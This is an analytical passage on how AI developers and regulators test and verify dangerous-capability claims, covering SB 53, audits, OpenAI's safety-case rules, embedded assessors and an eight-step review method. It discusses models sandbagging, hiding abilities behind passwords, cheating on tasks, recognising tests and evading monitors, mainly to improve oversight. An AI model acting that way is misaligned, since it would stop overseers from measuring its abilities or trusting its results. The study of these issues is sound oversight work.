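California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach tasks such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, testing whether a model has reached them, and using outside assessors. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

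Process records could satisfy most of this. The law requires a company to describe how it tests and then to do what it described. The invented company can describe its forty exercises, and it carried them out. If its framework had promised to use only tests of demonstrated sensitivity, it would now be in breach, so the law gives a cautious company a reason to leave that promise out. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Since these duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a single fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

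One provision, in SB 53, does address whether developers' claims are true. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. A company might violate it by announcing that its model could not break into defended networks when it could. However, the law exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable under the circumstances. The five evaluators do believe in their exercises, so the company would probably meet the good-faith condition. A court would then have to decide whether relying on a test that nobody has checked is reasonable. That is the right question, but it would come up only after something had gone wrong.

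*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, examines how California should carry out the law. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The study presents this as a way out of a dilemma, because legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. The law is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws will need.

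The trusting half of that bargain is much further along than the verifying half. SB 53 does not require the state or anyone else to repeat a developer's tests. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem, and they list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state still has to make. If a paragraph about qualified experts and a rigorous protocol is enough to explain "how we assess thresholds", developers will fill their frameworks with such paragraphs. They would report measurements under the same statute if California expected each framework to explain how the company knows that its tests would detect a dangerous model. New York and Illinois have legal frameworks inspired by SB 53, so California's interpretation may spread.

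### What a rating of frameworks can measure

These laws rely on companies' own frameworks, so the companies' promises matter more than they used to. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

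| Part of the framework | Best practice of all twelve combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk (who decides, who checks) | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risk (safeguards) | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risk | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 39% | 17% |

The combined score is highest for governance, which is largely a matter of process, and lowest for risk analysis, where companies set their thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, whereas some methods of risk analysis for frontier AI may not exist yet. This fits the idea that a procedure is easier to write down than a valid test. But the medians barely differ, because the typical company has written down little about either governance or risk analysis. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated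 executive in charge of risk was also zero.

The scores are useful for showing what a company has not committed to. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Many used phrases such as "may consider" even about pausing development, so an outsider cannot catch them breaking the promise. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker between versions without a clear explanation.

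They acknowledge two limits, which make the scores weak evidence of safety. A company may not do what its framework promises, and the scores record only whether a commitment is present, not its quality. If the invented company hired a consultant to write a framework with a numerical threshold, an internal auditor and a chief risk officer, its score would rise without any change to the forty exercises. A developer with excellent tests but a two-page policy would score badly. SaferAI also took its criteria from an AI risk management proposal that the rated companies had not agreed to follow, so a low score partly reflects disagreement about what a framework should contain.

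### Levels of assurance in an audit

An auditor can check more than a developer's framework. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves, since some audits are more thorough than others.

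At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. Auditors take still less for granted at higher levels, and at level 4 they can rule out any significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. The access auditors receive depends on the level of assurance, and can include a model's internals, training processes, computing budgets, governance records and interviews with staff.

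Higher levels mostly make the evidence more trustworthy. This is valuable, because an auditor at level 1 may never learn that a company withheld its worst results. But the invented company has deceived nobody, and a level 4 auditor with full access to its systems and records would confirm that the model completed two of forty exercises.

In a separate principle, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should be free to set their own metrics and criteria instead of checking the company's chosen ones, and that they must safeguard construct validity (whether tests measure what they are meant to measure). An auditor who took this seriously would ask how a known intruder scores on the exercises. An auditor who didn't could still issue a report with a high assurance level. The label gives only the level, so readers also need to know what the auditor did to find out whether the tests work.

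They themselves warn that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise". Their remedies include an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms, and audit findings that expire once their assumptions stop being true. The expiry rule suits AI well. Auditors of the forty exercises, for example, might specify that their findings hold only until someone finds a better way to prompt the model.

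*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assurance method should examine both process and outcomes, and that its designers should have empirical evidence that the method works. Researchers could get such evidence by giving auditors several files, some with a planted fault like the one-minute limit, and counting how many of the planted faults they find.

### OpenAI's rules for its own training runs

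OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases apply before a model is finished, when there may be no release to audit. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the guidelines describe a goal it is working towards. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news report, lists the guidelines' main requirements.

Many of the requirements are procedural. After one team writes the safety case for a training run, a member of another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. The leaders responsible for the run are accountable for the case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into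 account.

The dissenting report is the best of these because it assigns someone to say what would count against the conclusion. Nobody had that job in the Nimrod and bisphenol A cases. The report is still a document, though, and a dissenter without the time or computing power to run an experiment can only point out that one is missing. The vetoes add less because all the veto holders read the same document.

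Other requirements can't be met with documents. 卜 reports that the monitoring system must have high recall, which is another name for sensitivity. Engineers can measure it by planting known examples of misbehaviour. If the monitor catches 59 randomly chosen examples in a row, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of misbehaviour of that kind, because

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

To claim 99% recall, developers would need their monitor to catch 299 planted examples in a row. The guidelines sensibly ask for high recall on *known* kinds of misbehaviour, because nobody can plant an example of a kind they haven't thought of. Under another rule, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The pause needs no one's approval, but it happens only if the monitor raises the alert.

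OpenAI comes close to asking for evidence of appropriateness in its recommendations for outside evaluators. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that a report state what claim the test was meant to support and give the evidence that the result is valid. If the claim is about a model's best performance, the report should explain why the setup resembles what a capable user would build. If limits on tools or computing power hold a model back, then in OpenAI's words "the score does not measure the capability being claimed". The invented company's limit on commands is a clear example.

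The playbook gives figures that show why these details matter. In one hacking evaluation, AISI raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising, so the highest score was a lower bound on what the model could do. In a METR evaluation of GPT-5.4, the first estimate was that the model could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people read the transcripts and excluded successes that came from cheating. A process record could have been the same for both estimates unless it noted that someone had read the transcripts.

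The playbook lists five hazards for evaluators to check, including refusals, broken tasks and sandbagging. It does not list a positive control. It also leaves out propensity tests, which OpenAI thinks need more work.

### Assessors inside the company

The four organisations that OpenAI let in during November 2026 are mostly working on that harder kind of test. Their terms differ, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) lists several of them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

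| Assessor | What it can test for itself | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and training checkpoints | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with METR's own priorities and elicitation experiments | Has to stay within one run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The models it can reach, with some of its own tests | Cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
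| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Works primarily for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms treat conversations with staff and tests of models as different kinds of evidence. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

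Requiring a formal attestation has some merit, because engineers misremember things and an attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. It also gives OpenAI a say over whether unwelcome remarks reach the public. An attestation is a process record. It is good evidence that a monitor was off for a week, but poor evidence that no model misbehaved during that week, since the people attesting would not know.

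Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, which concerns how sensitive the detector is. If monitors notice one attempt in five, a model that made a single attempt would go unnoticed 80% of the time. A model that made ten would go unnoticed only about 11% of the time, if each attempt had an independent chance of discovery. A clean record would then be fair evidence against frequent subversion but weak evidence against a single attempt. But if the model never writes down the relevant reasoning, the monitors may miss all ten attempts for that same reason.

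Transluce's task is the most relevant to the gap in the invented company's file, because it concerns whether OpenAI's tests measure what they are supposed to. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests for access the company declined, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation. But OpenAI selects which of its tests Transluce sees and approves the staff who see them. A favourable report on a few selected tests would be weak evidence about the rest. The work starts only in December 2026, and the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in 2027.

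Critics have concentrated on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because "they help you find your blind spots." That is a good argument for informal process evidence. No document in the invented company's file describes the one-minute limit as a problem, but an engineer might bring it up in casual conversation. Apollo's terms make such a conversation less likely, because an assessor who hears from an employee not on an approved list has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

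### The argument over process rules

An advantage of process requirements is that regulators can enforce them now. California can check whether a developer has published a framework. It could not enforce a rule that no model may be able to break into a defended network, because there is no agreed test for that.

A duty to assess risks and report the results also stays relevant for longer than a required test score, because it applies to models that nobody has designed yet. A law that named a particular benchmark and passing score might be useless before it took effect.

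Records also give investigators evidence to examine. OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof logs of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use, and METR could find the missing answer in Anthropic's survey only because Anthropic had records to show it. Finally, some dangers, such as widespread password sharing among staff, don't show up in any test of a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without being released, and that risk also comes from a company's hardware and governance.

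The main argument against these rules is that people do what they are checked on. If a missing document brings a fine and an insensitive test does not, a company with a limited budget will spend it on documents rather than better tests. Those documents may then reassure the public more than they should. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, if a certificate helped its holder in court, companies would have good reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

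The same article gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools, and whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The law requires auditors to measure and compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. The example suggests that requiring measurement does not by itself solve the problem, because a legislature can accept a measurement with poor coverage as easily as a signature.

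Most of the advantages of process rules come from not naming a particular test, so a law could keep them and still require measurement. ISO/IEC 17025 lets the laboratory choose the method, then requires evidence that the method works. A law could similarly require any developer that relies on a low score to rule out a danger to report how a person or system known to have the relevant ability performs on the same test, or to explain why no such comparison is possible. A regulator could enforce this at once by checking whether the report includes the comparison or the explanation, and the rule would still apply when new models are released.

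Companies could still comply by making a poor comparison. The hypothetical company might hire the best intruder in the world, who completes all forty exercises in an afternoon, and announce that its test detects dangerous ability. This would show only that the test detects ability at that intruder's level. A much weaker model could still break into most corporate networks, so the comparison would need people or systems only just above the danger threshold. A regulator would need staff who know enough about hacking to judge whether the comparison met that condition.

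## How a reviewer can detect the substitution

Regulators, customers and journalists often have to judge a capability claim from a published report alone. Even if they know little about hacking or biology, they can learn a good deal by working through eight steps in order.

1. Write out the claim, with its capability, conditions and danger threshold.
2. Label each piece of evidence as a result, as support for the test's validity or coverage, or as support for the trustworthiness of the result.
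3. Cross out everything that supports only trustworthiness, and see whether the claim still stands.
4. Ask whether each record would look the same if the model had the capability.
5. Ask which result would have changed the decision, and whether the developer fixed it beforehand.
6. Ask for a positive control, a run of the test on a person or system known to have the capability.
7. Check the number of tasks and attempts, the comparison group and the margin of error.
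8. Read some transcripts, or rerun part of the test.

Steps 1 to 5 need only the report. The others usually need data or access that the developer has to provide.

### The eight steps applied to an invented report

Suppose the invented company's report contains this passage:

> The model cannot break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. Five penetration testers, with an average of eleven years' experience, gave it forty exercises designed by specialists to cover the techniques that real intruders use. It completed two. We had decided beforehand that any score below ten would count as safe. The testers followed a written protocol and ticked off every step. Our software logged the exact version of the model, and a second team checked every score against the logs. We used prompts we had refined on three earlier models. Testing took three weeks, which is longer than our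 policy requires. The head of testing and the head of safety have reviewed the results and approved this conclusion.

A reviewer who has only this passage does not know that the software cut off commands after a minute or that all forty exercises used small Linux networks.

The claim, written out in full (step 1), covers every well-defended corporate network, any number of attempts, and any tools an intruder might give the model. The company gives a cut-off score but never describes the weakest ability that would worry it, so the reviewer can't tell what a score of ten is supposed to mean. The passage mentions techniques but no networks, so the reviewer can already ask which networks the exercises imitate.

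The next table covers steps 2 and 4.

| Evidence in the passage | What it supports | Same if the model could break in? |
|---|---|---|
| The model completed two of forty exercises | The result | Nobody knows |
| Specialists designed the exercises | Validity and coverage | Yes |
| The company refined its prompts on earlier models | Validity (elicitation) | Yes |
| The testers have eleven years' experience | Mostly trustworthiness | Yes |
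| Ticked protocol, version log and second team's check | Trustworthiness | Yes |
| Testing took three weeks | Mostly trustworthiness | Yes |
| Two senior people signed | Trustworthiness | Yes, for the same score |

Crossing out the last four rows (step 3) leaves a score of two and the company's assurance, which no result supports, that its exercises and prompts were good. The reviewer then restores the records, because without them the score might be a typing error, but they don't show that the exercises and prompts were good.

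The signatures need a little more thought. The two heads would presumably have refused to sign if the model had completed thirty exercises, so their signatures do depend on how the model performed. But the reader already knows the score. For a model that scored two,

odds after the signatures = odds before × P(signed if dangerous) / P(signed if harmless),

and if the two heads looked only at the score and the paperwork, the two probabilities are equal and the odds don't move. The signatures would add something if one of the signers had watched the model fail and understood why. In that case the report should describe what that person saw.

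Step 3 would have detected the substitution in a real case. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examines the safety case for a European plan to let aircraft fly closer together vertically. Four statements supported its claim that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crews' training design was valid. Only one was relevant to validity. The other three reported that various parts of the training had been specified.

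The company does fairly well on step 5, because it fixed its cut-off before the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. But the company gives no reason for choosing ten. A cut-off of 39 would have made the test worse, even if the company had fixed it a year ahead in front of a witness.

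There is no positive control (step 6). Greenwell and colleagues list "arguing from ignorance" among 33 common fallacies in safety arguments. People commit this fallacy when they support a claim by citing the lack of evidence against it without having searched thoroughly enough for that evidence. The forty exercises are a search for such evidence, but nobody has shown that the search was thorough enough.

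On step 7, the company doesn't state how many attempts the model had at each exercise. Two successes in forty are compatible with a success rate of up to about 15% on networks like those in the test, so "cannot" is too strong. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends that researchers who find no effect calculate the smallest effect they could have detected and report it in the same sentence as the finding.

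This calculation is needed even when a control works. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and sound, reported a clear negative result, and its positive controls worked. The researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person had been too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

Small numbers can also weaken an otherwise excellent study of how much a model helps people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. They preregistered the main outcome, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core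 tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

So few people in either group of the trial finished that AI might have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. People with AI got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. The researchers report all this and describe the benefit as modest. A developer who quoted only "no significant difference" would be misusing the trial, because its result is consistent with a doubling of the success rate.

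For step 8, the reviewer could read a few failed attempts and might notice commands stopping after sixty seconds. Rerunning some failures with longer time limits, more attempts and better prompts is better still, because the reviewer need not know where the fault lies. If three of five failed exercises then succeed, something in the original setup was holding the model back. The original result becomes more convincing if the model still fails. In a similar check, the study of emotion and sound cleaned its data in a way that made a known effect easier to see, and the effect it was looking for still did not appear.

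### The smallest repair

The company could keep its version log and its second team's check, drop the three weeks and the eleven years, and add this:

> In a pilot, professional intruders using the same software as the model kept failing because the software stopped any command after one minute. We removed the limit. Fourteen others, who had each broken into a small, defended Linux network in the past year, then each completed between 12 and 31 exercises. The model completed four, with ten attempts at each exercise. An outside reviewer read twenty of the model's failed attempts, chosen at random, and found no other fault in the software. We conclude that the model is less able than these intruders to break into networks of this kind.

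The company now reports a control, describes the limits and attempts, narrows its claim to the networks it tested, and lets an outsider read transcripts. The cut-off of ten now has a reason, because all fourteen scored higher. The pilot group includes none of the fourteen, since anyone who had already tried the exercises would do better the second time.

Even with twenty clean transcripts, the new passage can't rule out a fault in up to about 14% of the failed attempts. Its narrower claim also doesn't cover large Windows networks, so a customer who runs one learns little from it. If the model had completed seventeen exercises after the limit was removed, the repair would have failed, and the company would have had to withdraw its claim and rely on safeguards.

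### What a positive control can prove

Software testers use positive controls for the same reason. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for the software that connects AI models to their tools, includes a test that the software does not show a model the contents of a file outside the permitted folder. Software that never shows the model any file would also pass, so the benchmark opens the same file by another route to confirm that it is readable. If it cannot, it changes the pass to a fail. A reviewer assessing a rule-out claim can likewise treat a low score as no evidence until a positive control has worked.

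Human experts are often the most practical control because they are available before any dangerous model exists. They have to work through the same software as the model, with the same tools and limits. If the fourteen intruders had used their own laptops, they would have finished their exercises easily and nobody would have discovered the one-minute limit. The experts should also be only just skilled enough to cross the danger threshold.

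A human control shows that the exercises are possible and that a low score is meaningful for people, but not that an equally dangerous model would score as well as they do. A model might break into networks by trying thousands of variations that no person would have the patience for, and the exercises might not reward that. Human results also can't show whether the evaluators' prompts brought out the model's best work, or whether the model was trying.

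Running a model already known to have the capability tests more of the setup, including the prompts and the connection to the tools. For hacking tests, OpenAI's Astra has been a candidate since September 2026. If Astra completed only three of the forty exercises, the company would know that its test was broken. A score of 38 would show that the test detects ability at Astra's level, which may be far above the level that matters. The company would need OpenAI's permission and a version of Astra that doesn't refuse, since refusals would look like failures.

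Researchers can also build a control by hiding a capability in a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They knew how much ability was hidden because they could measure how well each model did with the password.

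Further training recovered most of the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example was often enough, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided the examples were not too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that the method may be unreliable when nobody can supply good examples, which might happen if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of any human.

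A locked model tests how well evaluators can elicit hidden abilities, but not whether the exercises resemble real networks. It may also be too easy to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes password-locked models as easy to unlock through prompting or further training, and points out that if almost any method can unlock a model, success shows only that the lock was weak. A model that had learned to hide its abilities for its own reasons might resist much longer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set a harder task, in which a team had to distinguish models that were underperforming on purpose from harmless ones. However, one team and five models are too few to estimate how often evaluators would succeed.

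The number of controls also matters. If all *n* controls score above the cut-off, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on sensitivity is 0.05^(1/*n*). The last column below assumes this sensitivity, no false alarms, and a 30% prior chance that the model is dangerous.

| Controls, all above the cut-off | Sensitivity is at least | Chance the model is dangerous after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29% |
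| 5 | 55% | 16% |
| 14 | 81% | 8% |
| 29 | 90% | 4% |

This calculation is cautious, and a reader with other reasons to trust the exercises may reasonably be more confident. It also assumes that the controls are independent, so fourteen colleagues who learned the same techniques at the same firm would count as fewer than fourteen independent controls.

### Two instruments for reviewers

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more formal instrument, an "evaluation contract" that evaluators write before they interpret any data. The idea comes from self-driving car data. California used to collect reports of how often self-driving systems disengaged during tests, but developers chose their own cars, routes and conditions, so a low count might have meant a good system or easy roads. Companies with more cars on the road tend to report more crashes,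 and federal crash reports don't include the miles driven, which are needed to adjust for this. Both sets of data may be accurate and still be useless for ranking companies.

The contract has five parts. The evaluator defines the capability, states how many opportunities there were to succeed or fail, defines the conditions the claim covers, documents how events got into the data, and states who had access and who chose the comparison. If a reviewer applied the contract to the invented company's passage, the second part would show that nobody reported the number of attempts, and the third that nobody described the networks. The fourth might show the one-minute limit, if the person filling it in considered a cut-off command worth reporting.

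Lin and colleagues designed the contract for comparing systems that are already in use, so it fits a rule-out claim imperfectly. In particular, it has no item for a positive control. They present it as a concept and say further study is needed on how well it transfers beyond self-driving cars. Its best feature is that the evaluator has to begin with the claim.

The other instrument, from *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), rates how well a study supports a claim about a model. It has three lists of questions, which cover construct validity, whether the study covers the whole capability, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The third list includes questions about unrealistic conditions, poor elicitation and models that recognise the test. On each list, the study scores "reasonable",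 "proceed with caution" or "insufficient".

A single "insufficient" makes the claim "speculative", however good the other scores are. This is a sensible rule for detecting the substitution, because a developer can't make up for an invalid test by doing well elsewhere. Otherwise, the verdict is weak if most scores are "caution" and strong if most are "reasonable". That part of the rule is too generous, because a study can earn the strongest verdict even though its results may not hold outside the laboratory.

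Uuk and colleagues applied the rubric to 19 studies of properties that might help a model escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Some studies covered more than one property, which gave 25 ratings. None scored "reasonable" on whether the result would hold outside the experiment, and only one did on coverage. They note that researchers may never be able to responsibly improve on this for the most dangerous properties, because they can't release a model to see whether it spreads.

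The only finding rated as strongly supported was a negative one from a 2025 study, which found that models lacked situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Newer models soon made it a poor guide. By late 2026, in almost every alignment test, the most advanced models were considering whether they were being tested, although recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness. A reviewer who uses the rubric should therefore also check the date of each study.

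The verdicts depend heavily on the rater. Three people scored each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. Uuk and colleagues also considered how other raters might have scored the studies. A stricter rater would have changed the verdicts on six of the eight properties, and a more lenient one would have changed four and reversed the verdict on situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues describe their rules as a transparent procedure, not a validated instrument, and no independent standard exists to validate them against. The separate scores are therefore more useful than the final label, because a reader can see which score to dispute.

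### How well reviewers find flawed arguments

Few researchers have studied whether people who read safety arguments notice their flaws. Greenwell and colleagues had two people separately read three real safety cases and then compare their findings. In the safety case for a plan to fly aircraft closer together, one reader flagged 15 flaws and the other 18, with four in common. All four were of the same type, and nearly every flaw of that type came from one inference that recurred throughout the argument. One reader stopped marking it after the first few times, so these counts exaggerate the disagreement. But the readers also flagged 13 flaws of other types between them and agreed on none of those.

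On a safety case for European airspace as a whole, they flagged ten and eight, with four in common. Biologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of animal populations. If the two readers worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to spot, the document contained about

10 × 8 / 4 = 20 flaws,

of which they found 14. On a safety case for storing nuclear waste, one reader flagged three flaws and the other none, and they later agreed that one of the three was sound reasoning after all.

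The study can't give a detection rate, because nobody knew the true number of flaws and the readers decided between themselves what counted as one. The readers also weren't experts in air traffic or nuclear waste. But the study is a good reason to use more than one reviewer and to have each write down objections before seeing anyone else's.

Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether their list of fallacies would help students and engineers spot bad arguments. Well over a decade later, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, called the evidence for the value of safety cases in general "poor". The main study of whether safety cases work relied entirely on published literature and interviews with people who use them. Reports of large projects that had used them were little more than detailed anecdotes.

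The gap is understandable because companies rarely publish their safety cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same aircraft twice to compare the safety of two methods. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, stress that weak evidence does not show that safety cases fail. They want researchers to test rival explanations, including unflattering ones, of how safety cases might help or harm. No trial has tested the eight steps either. They are based on the arithmetic of evidence and on past failures, and a reviewer who applies them badly will miss problems.

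### When the evidence exists but outsiders cannot see it

A reviewer who follows the steps will also raise some false alarms. A developer may have run a good control and left it out to save space, or withheld its exercises because they would teach people to hack. A fair reviewer therefore writes "not shown" and sends the developer questions. The answers can matter, as when examples that Anthropic gave METR privately made the risk look lower than the published report had.

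Many of the answers are safe to publish. The scores of fourteen intruders or the length of a time limit would not teach anyone to hack. Developers have a better reason to keep test questions secret, but they can often publish a sample. Reed and colleagues describe a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or reasoning and planning, and one example with the dangerous parts blacked out would have helped.

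If even a sample is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. A statement such as "We reviewed the evaluation and found it rigorous" is just another process record, whereas "People who could only just break into such networks completed 12 to 31 exercises" gives readers the measurement and keeps the exercises secret.

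Some doubts need more than a statement, and the right kind of access depends on the doubt.

| What the reviewer cannot tell | Access that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the exercises match the threshold | An expert reads them on the developer's premises |
| Whether the software or refusals caused the failures | Full transcripts chosen at random, and some reruns |
| Whether the developer prepared the model for the test | A test whose questions the developer never sees |
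| Whether the tested model is the released one | A published fingerprint of the model |

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team see the most sensitive material on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened one. Companies already accept similar terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers.

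Google DeepMind has tested a way to keep the questions secret from the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a secure computing environment in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the evaluator's questions. OpenMined, whose software ran the pilot, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators were the auditing group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, and that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google could not see the answers either.

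Isaac and colleagues worry mainly about models that score too high because they have seen the questions in training. For a rule-out claim, a score that is too low is the more serious risk, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. A double-blind test guards against both problems.

Outsiders currently cannot confirm that the model a developer tested is the one they are using, or that the published test transcripts are complete. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check*, proposes that developers publish a fingerprint computed from each released model and record every safety test transcript in a tamper-resistant environment. Developers would also deposit an exact copy of the model, to be released once more capable models are public anyway, so that people could check the old claims themselves.

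Double-blind tests and fingerprints make a result more trustworthy, but neither would have exposed the one-minute limit. Someone still has to look at the exercises or try them on a capable intruder.

The people best placed to do that often work for the developer. Lin and colleagues give the example of Waymo. Its researchers could compare its cars with human drivers over 7.14 million miles because the company had its own mileage records. An outsider with only the public crash reports could not have done this study. Lin and colleagues would let companies help evaluate their own systems as long as they disclose their methods and, where possible, someone independent repeats the work. The invented company could therefore run its own control and let an outsider choose five of the fourteen intruders to test again on fresh exercises. If it refused to give an outsider even the scores, the reviewer's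 verdict would remain "not shown", and anyone deciding whether to release the model should assume the test has not ruled out the danger.
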